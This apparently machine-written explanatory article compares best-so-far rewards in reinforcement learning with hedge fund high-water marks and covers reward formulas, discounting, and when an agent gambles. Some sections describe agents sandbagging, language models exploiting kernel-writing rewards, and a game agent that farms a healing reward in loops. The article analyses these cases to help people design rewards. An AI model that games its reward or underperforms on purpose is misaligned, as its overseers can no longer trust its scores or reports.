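# Risk-taking under best-so-far and high-water-mark rewards in reinforcement learning

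## Payment on a running maximum in hedge funds and in reinforcement learning

A best-so-far reward depends on the highest score a learning computer program has reached so far. In its simplest form, it rewards each increase in that score and gives nothing for a result below it. Hedge fund managers work under a very similar rule, because their performance fee usually applies only to gains above the fund's previous peak, called the high-water mark (or "the mark"). Economists have studied risk-taking by hedge fund managers for more than twenty years, and some of their results also apply to learning programs.

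### Terms from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts one step at a time in some environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Kalinin (2026), in *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy*, describes an agent that controls an electron microscope. At each step it either takes an image of part of a specimen or measures a spectrum there, and each action uses up some of a fixed budget of instrument time. (Kalinin ran the controller on stored measurements of a real specimen, not on a live microscope.)

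The agent's policy assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent has observed. Training adjusts those probabilities so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

The score measures how good a result is, and the reward is the number that training maximizes. The two can differ, and most of the difficulty with best-so-far rewards comes from this difference. In one of Kalinin's two set-ups, the score of a spectrum is the strength of the specimen's response in a chosen energy band. The reward is the amount by which a new spectrum's score exceeds the best earlier score, divided by a fixed scale. Weaker spectra and images receive zero reward.

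An episode is one complete run of the task. Kalinin's episodes end when the instrument time runs out. Designers often impose their own limit too. For example, *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Network Control with Application-Driven Objectives* (2025) caps each episode at 1,000 steps. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024) state in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* that training usually aims for a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards over an episode, where "expected" means averaged over all possible random outcomes.

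Many designers also shrink later rewards with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its size and a reward two steps away for 81%. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that an agent with a factor of 0 considers only the immediate reward, while an agent with a factor of 1 weighs all future rewards equally.

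### The hedge fund contract

A hedge fund pools money from institutions and wealthy individuals, and a manager invests it. The manager earns two fees. The management fee is a yearly percentage of the fund's assets, owed whether the fund rises or falls. The performance fee is a percentage of profit. Under a high-water mark, only profit above the mark counts, so the manager must recover past losses before earning the performance fee again.

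The US Securities and Exchange Commission's investor page *Hedge Funds* lists a typical management fee of 1–2% of assets and a performance fee of 15–20% of profit. The data firm HFR (2026) estimates that these fees averaged 1.33% and 15.83% at the end of 2025, and 1.25% and 17.92% for funds launched that year. Andrews and Gadgil (2024), in *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting*, cite one industry database in which roughly 85% of funds used a high-water mark in 2020.

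The high-water mark stops investors from paying repeatedly for the same gain. Drechsler points out in *Risk Choice under High-Water Marks* that total performance fees under this contract can never exceed the fund's largest cumulative gain. If the manager instead took a tiny fraction of every positive return, the investor in Drechsler's example would soon have nothing left, because a fund's value constantly fluctuates and the many small rises add up without limit even when the fund has no overall gain.

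### One series under both rules

In this example, a fund starts at 100 and is worth 120, 90, 115 and 130 at the end of the next four years. It charges a 20% performance fee. An agent with a plain best-so-far reward gets the same numbers as its scores over four steps. The shortfall in the table is how far the current value is below the mark.

| Year or step | Value or score | Mark beforehand | Shortfall afterwards | Manager's performance fee | Agent's reward |
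|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | – | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | 120 | 100 | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| 2 | 90 | 120 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 115 | 120 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 130 | 120 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

In the third year, the fund gains almost 28%, but the manager earns no performance fee because 115 is still below 120. The agent likewise receives no reward for climbing back from 90 to 115.

Over the whole series the agent earns 30, which is the final maximum (130) minus the starting score (100). The path between them doesn't affect the total, so an agent that went straight from 100 to 130 and stayed there would also earn 30, as would one that fell to 10 on the way. The manager's fees total 6, a fifth of the same 30. If both rules rewarded every rise, whether or not it set a new peak, the agent would earn 60 (20 + 25 + 15) for a net gain of 30, and could earn more by falling and climbing again.

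The table is simplified in two ways. First, it leaves out the fee's effect on the fund's value. Guasoni and Wang (2018), in *Hedge and Mutual Funds' Fees and the Separation of Private Investments*, define the mark as the running maximum of the fund's value after fees, so a fee of 4 in the first year would leave both the fund and the mark at 116. Second, the agent's column assumes a discount factor of 1. With a factor of 0.9, counting from the first reward, the same rewards are worth 20 + 0.729 × 10 = 27.29, so the timing of a record affects how much its reward is worth.

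The table also leaves out the management fee. At 1% of year-end assets, it would bring in 1.20, 0.90, 1.15 and 1.30. So the manager, unlike the agent, has some income in the bad years, and that income depends on the fund's current value.

### Gambling, sandbagging and reward exploitation

Gambling here means choosing a riskier action with a lower expected score because the reward counts gains more than losses. A long jumper whose best jump of the day decides the result can run at the board at full speed after recording a decent distance. The jumper will foul more often and may jump shorter on average, but a foul doesn't erase the earlier distance. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) gives a numerical example. An agent already has a 6 and can choose between an even chance of 12 or 0, which averages 6, and an even chance of 9 or 7, which averages 8. If only the best result counts,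 the agent keeps its 6 when it draws the 0, so the riskier choice yields 9 on average and the safer one 8.

The Securities and Exchange Commission warns investors that a performance fee could motivate a manager to take greater risks. Drechsler's analysis shows that a high-water mark can also lead the manager to cut risk as the fund falls further below it.

An agent sandbags when it holds back performance it could show now in order to raise its later reward. Suppose a pole vaulter earns a fixed bonus for each world record and could beat the current one by 10 centimetres. Raising the record one centimetre at a time would earn ten bonuses, while a single 10-centimetre improvement would earn one. Maguire (2026), in *Married man 'Mondo' Duplantis says trying for pole vault records*, reports that Armand Duplantis first broke the real record in 2020 and has raised it by one centimetre every time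 since, reaching 6.31 metres with his fifteenth record in March 2026. Maguire gives no motive, and the pattern alone can't show that Duplantis was holding anything back. The incentive to sandbag in the example comes from the fixed bonus. The plain best-so-far reward, without discounting, gives the same total reward for 10 centimetres at once as for ten single centimetres.

Reward exploitation means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of through better work. For example, someone who wants a personal best on a step counter can shake the phone. In machine learning, the flaw is often in the program that does the scoring. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) describes how language models trained to write fast kernels (small programs for graphics processors) may exploit the training reward or settle for trivially correct code that brings no meaningful speed-up. With a best-so-far reward, a single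 falsely high score can do lasting damage because every later legitimate result has to beat it to earn reward.

### Where the mark can sit

A designer has to decide how long the mark lasts and which attempts share it.

A mark *within one episode* resets each time the task starts. Kalinin's microscope, for example, starts a new record in every measurement campaign. The agent in *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) repeatedly picks a numerical method for a minimization problem, so its mark is the lowest loss (error) so far. The agent observes this mark, and its reward depends on how far each choice improves on it and on how much of the budget remains. *Kevin* (2025), in which a model revises its own code over several turns, considers scoring each sequence of kernels by its best member, since the model may write a correct kernel on one turn and break it on the next while trying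 something more aggressive. This scoring would exclude every turn after the best one from training, wasting the computing time spent on those turns.

A mark *across a whole training run* never resets. Suppose the agent from the table finishes with 130 and scores 130 again in the next episode. It earns another 30 if the mark restarts at 100 each episode, but nothing for the same performance if the mark covers the whole run. Exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, have a similar problem. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) reports that a bonus computed from all of an agent's past experience shrinks during training and eventually runs out, while a bonus computed within each episode stays larger for most of training. The parallel isn't exact, but rewards from a mark that never resets should run out for the same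 reason.

In some tasks the designer plainly wants a lasting high-water mark. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model on a single open problem and defines a discovery as any solution that beats the best known one. The run makes 512 attempts at each of 50 training steps and returns the best solution. In one kernel-writing competition, the method found a kernel that took 1,161 microseconds on an H100 graphics processor, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. The policy is only a means of finding the best solution, so its average attempt can be poor. The high-water mark defines success, but the training signal is a separate formula that favours high scores.

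A mark can also be set across a group of independent attempts at the same task, where each attempt has to beat the others. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, study training for the expected best score among k attempts, known as max@k. In one form of the calculation, an attempt gets credit for its gain over the best of the others. If four attempts score 120, 90, 115 and 130, the last gets 10 and the rest get nothing. The 120 earned 20 in the table, but it earns nothing here because the order of the attempts no longer matters and 130 beats it. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that training for the best of a set in this way keeps a model's answers varied, which helps it solve more problems.

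### What a manager has and a policy lacks

Besides the performance fee, a manager has a career to protect and often personal money in the fund. Andrews and Gadgil, summarizing earlier theory, say that both may restrain a manager who has fallen behind, while a short horizon or a good job offer elsewhere may encourage more risk. Because clients can leave, a manager may play safe to avoid dismissal, or take more risk in the hope of recovering before clients withdraw their money. Guasoni and Wang model a manager who invests private wealth alongside the fund. They conclude that a long horizon reduces the conflict between manager and clients, so a model needs short horizons to produce a serious conflict.

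None of this applies to a trained policy unless the designer builds it in. The policy has only a reward, an episode length and a reset rule. Nothing after the end of an episode counts, so a disastrous score on the last step does not reduce the reward for a record already set. If the mark resets with each episode, the agent is like a manager who can close a losing fund and open a new one the next day at no cost. The designer can imitate dismissal by ending the episode when the score falls too low, and a management fee by adding a small reward at every step in proportion to the current score. The standard training objective is also risk-neutral in the reward, since it is the expected sum, whereas Guasoni and Wang's manager is risk-averse to some degree.

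This makes the policy easier to analyse in one respect. A designer can look up the episode length in a configuration file, while an economist has to guess at a manager's outside options. But a manager can read the contract and change strategy on the first day, whereas a policy changes only through training on actions the agent has tried. An incentive to gamble therefore means that training is likely to move policies towards gambling, not that a particular policy will learn to gamble. The manager also knows the current mark, which the agent has access to only if the designer includes it in the observations, as Kalinin does.

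How much this matters depends on how the results are used. Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020) observe in *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* that in drug discovery the agent only needs to find the best molecule, and the poor candidates it passes on the way don't count against it. Investors in the fund from the table had 120 at the end of one year and 90 at the end of the next, and the earlier peak didn't help anyone who needed the money then. So before using a best-so-far reward, a designer has to determine whether people will use only the best result or will also be affected by the others.

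## Writing a best-so-far reward and choosing among its forms

A designer who needs only the best result can write the reward in several ways. They differ in when the agent receives reward, whether the size of an improvement counts, and whether the agent can get more reward by letting its results worsen and then improving them again.

### Four formulas

Let s be the score after a step and h the high-water mark before that step. The table shows what four forms of the reward give an agent that starts at 100 and then scores 120, 90, 115 and 130. The record bonus is 10, and the milestones are scores of 110 and 125, worth 15 each.

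| Form | Reward at each step | Rewards in the example | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain best-so-far reward | max(0, s − h) | 20, 0, 0, 10 | 30 |
| Final maximum | 0 until the last step, then the highest score minus the starting score | 0, 0, 0, 30 | 30 |
| Record bonus | 10 if s is above h, otherwise 0 | 10, 0, 0, 10 | 20 |
| Milestone reward | 15 the first time the score reaches each milestone | 15, 0, 0, 15 | 30 |

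The plain form and the final maximum always give the same total, but the final maximum gives the agent no feedback until the episode ends. The learning algorithm must then determine which of many actions produced the good result.

A record bonus does not depend on the size of the improvement, so a score of 101 on the first step would have earned as much as 120. The bonus suits tasks where a judge can tell which of two results is better but not by how much. It also rewards the agent for splitting one large improvement into many small ones.

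To set milestones, the designer must know the stages of the task in advance. Improvement beyond the last milestone earns no further reward, so a final score of 500 in the example would earn the same as 130.

### Turning a maximum into a sum

Nägele and colleagues turn the highest score into a sum of rewards, which standard training software can maximize. The agent observes the highest score so far, h, along with its usual observations. After each step it receives a reward of max(0, s − h), where s is the current score, and h then becomes max(h, s).

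The conversion works because the reward at each step is the amount by which h rises, so the rewards add up to the last h minus the first (a telescoping sum). Nägele and colleagues prove that the expected sum of the new rewards equals the expected maximum for every policy, including in random environments. Any standard algorithm can therefore train on the new rewards without modification. The same method works for other objectives, such as the lowest score or the ratio of average return to volatility. At each step, the agent receives the change in the objective as its reward and observes whatever is needed to calculate it.

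The total reward depends on how the designer treats the first score. In Nägele and colleagues' version, the first score sets h and the agent earns that whole score, so the total equals the maximum. If the first score sets h but earns no reward, the total is the maximum minus the first score, and an agent that controls its first score could earn more by starting badly. Starting h at a fixed number avoids this, but if that number is too high, the agent earns nothing for its early improvements.

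A second version of the mapping needs only the changes in the score. It tracks the shortfall h, which starts at 0. After each change c, the agent receives max(0, c − h), and h becomes max(0, h − c). In the example, the changes +20, −30, +25 and +15 give rewards of 20, 0, 0 and 10, as before, and shortfalls of 0, 30, 5 and 0.

Nägele and colleagues used this second version for problems in which an agent repeatedly modifies something to improve it. In one, the agent had 20 steps per episode to simplify a diagram of a quantum process by reducing its number of nodes. The ordinary reward was the reduction in nodes at each step, so the agent lost reward whenever it added nodes. Agents trained with this reward needed about twice as many training steps to reach the best performance as those trained with the best-so-far reward. Nägele and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration, since an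 agent that loses nothing for temporarily adding nodes can more easily learn simplifications that require doing so. An agent with the best-so-far reward also doesn't have to learn when to stop.

The advantage depended on the task. When agents built programs that prepare states for quantum error correction, the best-so-far version improved a combined measure of learning speed and performance by 3% to 62% on average, depending on the problem. When they searched for new error-correcting codes, the best-so-far version made almost no difference. In episodes of many hundreds of steps, learning started slowly, possibly because an untrained agent mostly makes things worse and so gets zero reward at almost every step. Nägele and colleagues suggest starting with short episodes and lengthening them during training.

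### What discounting changes

With a discount factor γ below 1, the rises no longer add up to the final maximum. In the example, the discounted total is

(1 − γ)(h₁ + γh₂ + γ²h₃) + γ³h₄ − h₀,

where h₀ is the starting score of 100 and h₁ to h₄ are the marks after each step (120, 120, 120 and 130). With γ = 0.9 it gives the 27.29 calculated earlier. The weights on h₁ to h₄ add up to 1, so the agent is maximizing a weighted average of the mark over the episode, not its final value.

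In a short episode, most of the weight falls on the final mark. Over 1,000 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, however, the first 100 marks carry 63% of the weight and the final one almost none. An agent trained this way would take a rise of 10 now over a rise of 30 that comes 150 steps later, because discounting shrinks the later rise to 6.6. A designer who wants the best final result should use a factor of 1, or one close enough to 1 that it hardly shrinks a reward at the end of the episode. A factor of 0.9999 leaves about 90% of a reward after 1,000 steps.

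Milestone rewards have the same problem. In *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a video game in which the player collects creatures and uses them in battles. When the agents could choose their first creature, they consistently took Charmander, although Squirtle is the best choice against Brock, the first major opponent. Reaching Squirtle takes one more action, which delays the reward for obtaining a creature by one step. Beating Brock takes more than 3,000 steps, and a discount factor of 0.997 shrinks a reward that far away to about one eight-thousandth of its size.

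Veviurko and colleagues instead discount each score according to its step and then take the maximum, so a later score must be higher to beat an earlier one. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that scored 1 has to score more than 2 to beat it 70 steps later.

### Why the agent needs to observe the mark

An example from Veviurko and colleagues shows why the agent's observations should include the mark, h. The agent chooses between an even chance of 12 or 0 and an even chance of 9 or 7. With a mark of 6, the riskier option gives the higher expected maximum, by 9 to 8. With no earlier result, the safer option does, by 8 to 6. The two options are equal at a mark of 4. An agent that can't observe the mark has to treat a mark of 6 and no earlier result alike, so it will choose wrongly in one of those cases.

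Nägele and colleagues measure the loss in a two-step problem where the objective is the lower of two rewards. The first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with 90% probability and −2 otherwise. The gamble is the better choice only after a 1. An agent that remembers the first reward averages −0.15, while an earlier method that ignores it always takes the certain 0 and averages −0.5.

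The same issue undermined an early algorithm for maximum rewards. Many reinforcement-learning methods estimate the value of an action, which is the average total reward that follows it. They use the Bellman equation, which sets this value equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. Gottipati and colleagues instead set the value equal to the larger of these two terms.

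Gottipati and colleagues tested the equation on a small grid with gold mines, where each episode lasted 11 steps. A path along the bottom row collected 27.5 in total, and its richest mine was worth 6. A path along the top row collected 26.8 but included a mine worth 9. In all ten training runs, the standard algorithm learned the bottom path and the modified one learned the top path. They also report state-of-the-art results in designing molecules that chemists could synthesize.

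The equation depends on movement not being random, as was the case in the grid. It first averages the possible later results and then compares the average with the reward just earned. For an agent that has just earned a 6, the equation values the riskier option at its average of 6 and the safer option at its average of 8. It therefore picks the safer option, although the riskier one has the higher expected maximum. Veviurko and colleagues show that the equation can undervalue an uncertain option but never overvalue it, so it makes an agent more cautious than the objective warrants.

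Veviurko and colleagues address this by adding the best reward so far to the state, so that the algorithm compares each possible result with it before averaging. They prove that the repeated updates converge, and they adapt two widely used algorithms, PPO and TD3, to the new objective. Nägele and colleagues describe their own method as effectively equivalent when the objective is the maximum reward, but it changes only the observations and rewards, whereas Veviurko and colleagues change the learning algorithm.

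Veviurko and colleagues tested their algorithms in a maze where the agent steers a ball. Some versions of the reward covered every cell, and others only every second, third or fourth cell along the way to the goal. The maximum-reward algorithms learned to reach the goal in every version, while the standard ones tended to learn poor policies when the rewarded cells were far apart. In a version that sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one, the new form of TD3 solved the maze, but a form based on Gottipati and colleagues' equation gave very inconsistent results.

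The new form of TD3 also learned to push and slide a puck to a target with a simulated robot arm, which standard TD3 failed to learn at all. Veviurko and colleagues suggest that the maximum is easier to learn because the value of reaching the goal is just its reward, whereas the standard value also depends on a changing estimate of future rewards. They counted an episode as a success if the agent reached the goal at any point, which suits the maximum, so the results don't show that the agent would stay at the goal or keep the puck there.

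### Rewarding gains without charging losses

A formula that rewards every rise in the score and ignores every fall, without keeping a mark, invites loops.

Pleines and colleagues gave their Pokémon agent such a reward to encourage healing. Whenever a creature regained health, the agent received 2.5 times the fraction regained, and it lost nothing when health fell. With Bulbasaur as the first creature, the agent learned to fight wild Zubats in a cave. Bulbasaur and Zubat each have a move that drains the opponent's health to restore their own, so the battles could go on almost indefinitely. Shortly before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent took it to a healing centre for another reward.

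These agents healed about 399 times per run, compared with 13 in the baseline, and never reached Cerulean City, the next major stage. The baseline used Squirtle, so part of the difference could come from the creature. Bulbasaur agents trained without the healing reward are a fairer comparison. They healed about 9 times per run and reached the city in 26% of runs.

The table compares three rewards for a creature that falls from full health (1.0) to 0.4 and recovers. It omits the factor of 2.5 and any discounting.

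| Change in health | Gains only | Gains minus losses | Rises above the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 0.4 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ten such loops | 6 | 0 | 0 |

With the factor of 2.5, each loop earns 1.5. Completing a story event, such as winning an important battle, earns 2 and can happen only once. Two loops therefore earn more than one event.

The running maximum prevents this because a recovery earns nothing until the agent passes its previous best. Loops can also arise by accident. In Drechsler's example of a fee on every positive return, ordinary fluctuations are enough to exhaust the investor's money, and a noisy score can reward a learning agent in the same way. If the score alternates between 50 and 51 for 1,000 steps, the agent collects 500 under a gains-only reward and 1 under the running maximum.

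However, the running maximum would be a poor way to reward healing, because the creature starts at full health and healing could never set a new record. When Pleines and colleagues removed the healing reward, the baseline agents almost stopped visiting healing centres and lost more ground after defeats, because players restart from the last centre they visited. Penalizing lost health as well as rewarding gains would fit better, since the player needs to stay healthy throughout.

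Even a gains-only reward doesn't always cause loops. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) gives a simulated robot arm a reward for each step that brings it closer to its target and no extra penalty for steps that take it further away. The arm could in principle collect this reward repeatedly by moving back and forth. But another part of the reward penalizes the arm at every step for its remaining distance, so such detours add to this penalty. When trained with an additional penalty for coming near obstacles, the arm reached its target without a collision in more than 88% of episodes.

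### Letting the agent move backwards

The running maximum also lets an agent lose progress without penalty. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark built from 58 levels of the *Sonic the Hedgehog* video games. Its official reward follows the character's horizontal position, so moving right earns reward and moving left loses it. Some levels can't be completed by only moving right. In one, the player has to go left for a while, a detour that takes an average player 20 to 30 seconds.

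Discounting makes such a detour look like a large loss. The game runs at about 15 steps per second, and Nichol and colleagues trained one of their algorithms with a discount factor of 0.99. If the agent gives up 100 points of reward and regains them 20 seconds later, the regained points are worth only about 5 at the time of the decision. Nichol and colleagues therefore rewarded their agents for increases in the furthest position reached during the episode, and report a "sizable performance boost" without giving a figure. The best agent still averaged only about 3,100 points on the official score, compared with 7,400 for human players. As Nichol and colleagues point out, the changed reward doesn't show the agent when or how to go back.

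Potential-based shaping also rewards progress but, unlike a best-so-far reward, it penalizes losses. The designer assigns each situation a potential, a number that reflects how promising it is. At each step the agent receives the task's own reward plus γ times the new potential, minus the old potential. Hao cites a proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Without further assumptions about the task, no other form of added reward guarantees this.

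Over an episode of T steps, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is γ^T times the final potential minus the starting potential. Suppose the potential is the creature's health and γ is 0.9. The loop from 1.0 to 0.4 and back earns −0.64 and then 0.50, while staying at 1.0 for two steps earns −0.10 twice. Both total −0.19 after discounting, so the loop gains nothing over staying. The designer should set the potential to 0 at the end of the episode, because otherwise the agent has an extra reason to finish where the potential is high.

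Because of this guarantee, shaping can help an agent learn a task faster but can't change which policy is best. If Nichol and colleagues had added shaping to the official Sonic reward, a detour that wasn't worth making before would still not have been worth making. A best-so-far reward changes the objective, which is useful when the original objective is wrong for the task but risky otherwise.

### Closest distance so far in robotics

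Robotics researchers often use a best-so-far reward to guide a robot towards a target. Since a smaller distance is better, the mark is the smallest distance reached so far. In *DexPBT*, Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robot hands to pick up objects and move them to a target. Once the hand has lifted the object, it earns a multiple of max(0, closest distance so far − current distance), plus a large bonus for reaching the target.

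The total reward for progress can't exceed a fixed multiple of the initial distance. Petrenko and colleagues explain that this stops the robot from hovering near the target to collect reward at every step. Their reward for lifting has no such cap, because the robot earns 20 times the object's height at every step until the object is 15 centimetres above the table. If height is in metres, holding the object at 14 centimetres forever would earn a discounted total of 280 with their discount factor of 0.99. The one-time bonus for passing 15 centimetres is 300, so lifting the object higher is better, but only slightly if the robot rarely succeeds afterwards.

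*SimToolReal* (2026) uses the same kind of reward for a robot hand that handles tools, and resets the mark for each new target position. A reset like this is safe only if the agent can't trigger it easily. Here the agent has to reach the current target first, and dropping the object back onto the table ends the episode. In some tasks, including two-handed ones such as opening an object, *ContactExplorer* (2026) counts progress towards the mark only while the robot has the required contact with the object.

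These projects differ in whether the policy observes the mark. Petrenko and colleagues include the closest distances in the policy's observations. *SimToolReal* gives them only to the critic, the part of the training system that estimates future reward, and Nichol and colleagues' agents see only the game screen. Agents that couldn't observe the mark still learned, probably because moving towards the target is usually right whatever the mark is. Hiding the mark does more harm when the best action depends on the shortfall, as in the choice between a safe and a risky option, particularly near the end of an episode.

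A good progress reward doesn't guarantee a good solution. *Play2Perfect* (Lum, Kedia and colleagues, 2026) tried to train a robot hand to assemble parts, with rewards for grasping, lifting and following ten waypoints. Without earlier practice in handling objects, the hand never succeeded in 24 hours of training. In an easier version, with the part propped up on a stand, it succeeded almost every time after more than 100 hours, but it did so by balancing the part on its thumb. When the researchers pushed on the part with 10 newtons of force, the success rate fell to about 20%.

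### Which form suits which task

| Task | Suitable reward | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for one good molecule, program or circuit | Plain best-so-far reward, with the mark in the observations | Use little or no discounting |
| A short search with a score only at the end | Final maximum | Expect slower learning in longer episodes |
| Finding the best of several independent attempts | An objective for the whole group, such as max@k | Don't let the order of the attempts affect the reward |
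| Improving something that judges can rank but not measure | Record bonus | Set a minimum size for a record where possible |
| Completing a task with known stages | Milestone reward | Give the essential stages enough weight |
| Reaching a target that may require detours | Closest distance so far, plus a bonus for success | Make sure the agent can't reset the mark cheaply |
| Keeping health, charge or stock at a high level | Gains minus losses | Check that the agent still accepts necessary losses |
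| Learning a task faster when its own reward is already right | Potential-based shaping | Set the potential to 0 at the end of the episode |

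## Predicting when the agent will gamble

A best-so-far reward does not penalize a loss when it happens, but the agent has to make up the shortfall before it can receive more reward. The shortfall reduces the agent's future reward more when many steps remain than when the episode is about to end. The same reward can therefore make an agent cautious early in an episode and reckless near the end.

### A safe action and a risky one

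In this example, an agent chooses between two actions at every step. The safe action adds 1 to its score. The risky action adds 5 with probability 0.3 and subtracts 5 otherwise, so it lowers the score by 2 on average. The agent earns the plain best-so-far reward without discounting, and it observes its shortfall and the number of steps left.

On the last step, an agent at the mark earns 1 from the safe action and 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 on average from the risky one. The 70% chance of a loss doesn't reduce its reward, so it does better by gambling.

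With two steps left, the first step also affects how much the agent can earn on the last one. The safe action earns 1 and keeps the agent at the mark for the last step, which is worth 1.5, so the total is 2.5. If the risky action succeeds, the agent earns 5 and is again at the mark. If it fails, the agent is 5 points below the mark and can't set a new record in one step. The risky action's expected total is 0.3 × (5 + 1.5) = 1.95, so the safe action is better.

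When the agent is one point below the mark, the safe action only makes up the shortfall and earns nothing itself. With two steps left, the safe action is worth the 1.5 that the agent can expect from the last step. The risky action is worth 0.3 × (4 + 1.5) = 1.65, so the agent gambles. With three steps left, the safe action returns the agent to the mark with two steps to go, which is worth 2.5. For the risky action, the chance of success contributes 0.3 × (4 + 2.5) = 1.95. A loss leaves the agent 6 points below the mark, where it needs two successes in a row to earn 4, which is worth 0.09 × 4 = 0.36. This adds 0.7 × 0.36 ≈ 0.25, for a total of about 2.2, so the safe action is better.

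The table extends the calculation. Each cell gives two expected total rewards, first for the safe action and then for the risky one, assuming the agent chooses the better action at every later step. The higher number is in bold.

| Shortfall | 1 step left | 2 steps left | 3 steps left | 4 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 / **1.50** | **2.50** / 1.95 | **3.50** / 2.57 | **4.50** / 3.08 |
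| 1 | 0 / **1.20** | 1.50 / **1.65** | **2.50** / 2.20 | **3.50** / 2.60 |
| 2 | 0 / **0.90** | 1.20 / **1.35** | 1.65 / **1.84** | **2.50** / 2.23 |
| 3 | 0 / **0.60** | 0.90 / **1.05** | 1.35 / **1.48** | 1.84 / **1.87** |

In every cell, the agent plays safe if it can climb back to the mark one point at a time and still have at least two steps left. Otherwise it gambles.

An agent that starts at the mark with ten steps left therefore plays safe nine times and gambles on the last step. Gambling there instead of playing safe raises its expected best score from 10 to 10.5 but lowers its expected final score from 10 to 7. This helps a designer who needs only the best result but hurts one who has to use the final result.

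### What a loss costs the agent

At the mark, the risky action earns 0.5 more than the safe one immediately and fails 70% of the time. It is therefore better only if a loss reduces the agent's later reward by less than 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.71. More generally, compared with an action that keeps it at the mark, an agent does better by gambling when

extra immediate reward > γ × p × (V₀ − V₁),

where γ is the discount factor, p is the probability of a loss, V₀ is the expected later reward at the mark and V₁ is the expected later reward after a loss.

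In the example, a loss on the last step doesn't reduce the agent's future reward, but a loss with two steps left reduces it by 1.5. In a long episode the reduction approaches 5, because the agent needs five safe steps to return to the mark.

Suppose instead the task returns the agent to the mark after every loss, without penalty. With two steps left, the risky action is now worth 0.3 × (5 + 1.5) + 0.7 × 1.5 = 3.0, compared with 2.5 for the safe one. A loss doesn't reduce later rewards under this rule, so the agent gambles on every step, however long the episode.

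*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) finds a similar division for agents that have to stop when a budget runs out, although their rewards don't depend on a mark. It splits the expected reward into two terms. The first covers immediate rewards and encourages risk, because the agent doesn't bear the part of a loss that exceeds its budget. The second covers future rewards, which the agent can collect only if it stays within budget, and encourages caution.

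### One payment on a fixed date

Economists often treat a performance fee as a call option, a contract that pays the amount by which a price exceeds a set level, called the strike, and nothing if the price is lower. The lecture slides *Managerial Risk Incentives* set out a model that Carpenter published in 2000, in which a manager holds an option of this kind with a fixed end date. The manager's pay is

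α × max(0, X − P) + K,

where X is the fund's value on the end date, P is the strike, α is the manager's share and K is fixed pay plus outside wealth. The manager is risk-averse, trades continuously and can't cancel out the option by trading privately.

A fund that ends just above the strike pays this manager barely more than a worthless one. Under the manager's best strategy, the fund therefore ends either at zero or well above the strike.

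As the fund's value falls towards zero, the share that the manager holds in risky assets grows without limit. As the value rises far above the strike, that share approaches the constant level the manager would choose if paid a plain percentage of profits. Moving the end date further away also brings the share closer to that level.

The end of an episode has the same effect on a learning agent. But two of Carpenter's results don't carry over, because they depend on the manager's risk aversion. Giving the manager more options reduces risk-taking, and a manager who is ahead near the end date may take less risk than one without an option. In both cases the manager is compensating for the option, which magnifies the effect of changes in the fund's value on the manager's pay. A standard reinforcement-learning agent isn't risk-averse, and multiplying all its rewards by ten doesn't change which action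 is best.

*Incentive Contracts and Hedge Fund Management* (Jackwerth and Hodder, 2006) also models a risk-averse manager. Over a single year, the manager's risk-taking varies widely with the fund's value and is high just below the mark as the end of the year approaches. This matches the example agent that is one point below the mark with two steps left. When the manager is evaluated each year for several years, risk-taking soon moderates if the fund does reasonably well.

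However, some gambling remains in the longer version. When the manager can choose to close the fund, she takes more risk as its value nears the level at which she would close it.

### No fixed end date

*High-water marks* (Panageas and Westerfield, 2009) removes the end date. Its manager is risk-neutral, earns only a performance fee and can keep running the fund after any loss that leaves some money in it. The manager holds a constant, finite share of the fund in risky assets, even though risk neutrality and an option-like contract might seem certain to lead to unlimited risk-taking. Panageas and Westerfield conclude that such contracts encourage risk-seeking only in combination with a finite horizon.

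A high-water mark works like a series of options. The manager receives a payment at each new peak, which also raises the strike for the next payment. A loss pushes all later payments further away.

Drechsler gives the formula as a special case of a more general model. Let μ and σ be the average return and volatility of the risky asset, and r the interest rate on the safe one. The manager invests this share of the fund in the risky asset:

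π = (μ − r) / σ² × 1 / (1 − η).

η lies between 0 and 1 and equals A / (A + ω), where ω = (μ − r)² / 2σ² measures how good the investment is. A is the sum of the manager's impatience, the chance that the fund closes at random and the rate at which investors withdraw money, minus r, because the mark in this model rises at rate r. Anything that makes the future less valuable to the manager increases A, which increases the risk the manager takes.

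A finite share can still be very large. If the risky asset has 10% volatility and earns 2% more than the safe one, and A is 18% a year, then η is 0.9 and the manager invests 20 times the fund's value, nearly all of it borrowed. With a 20% performance fee, the manager's expected pay is finite only if η is above 0.83, so the last factor in the formula is at least 6.

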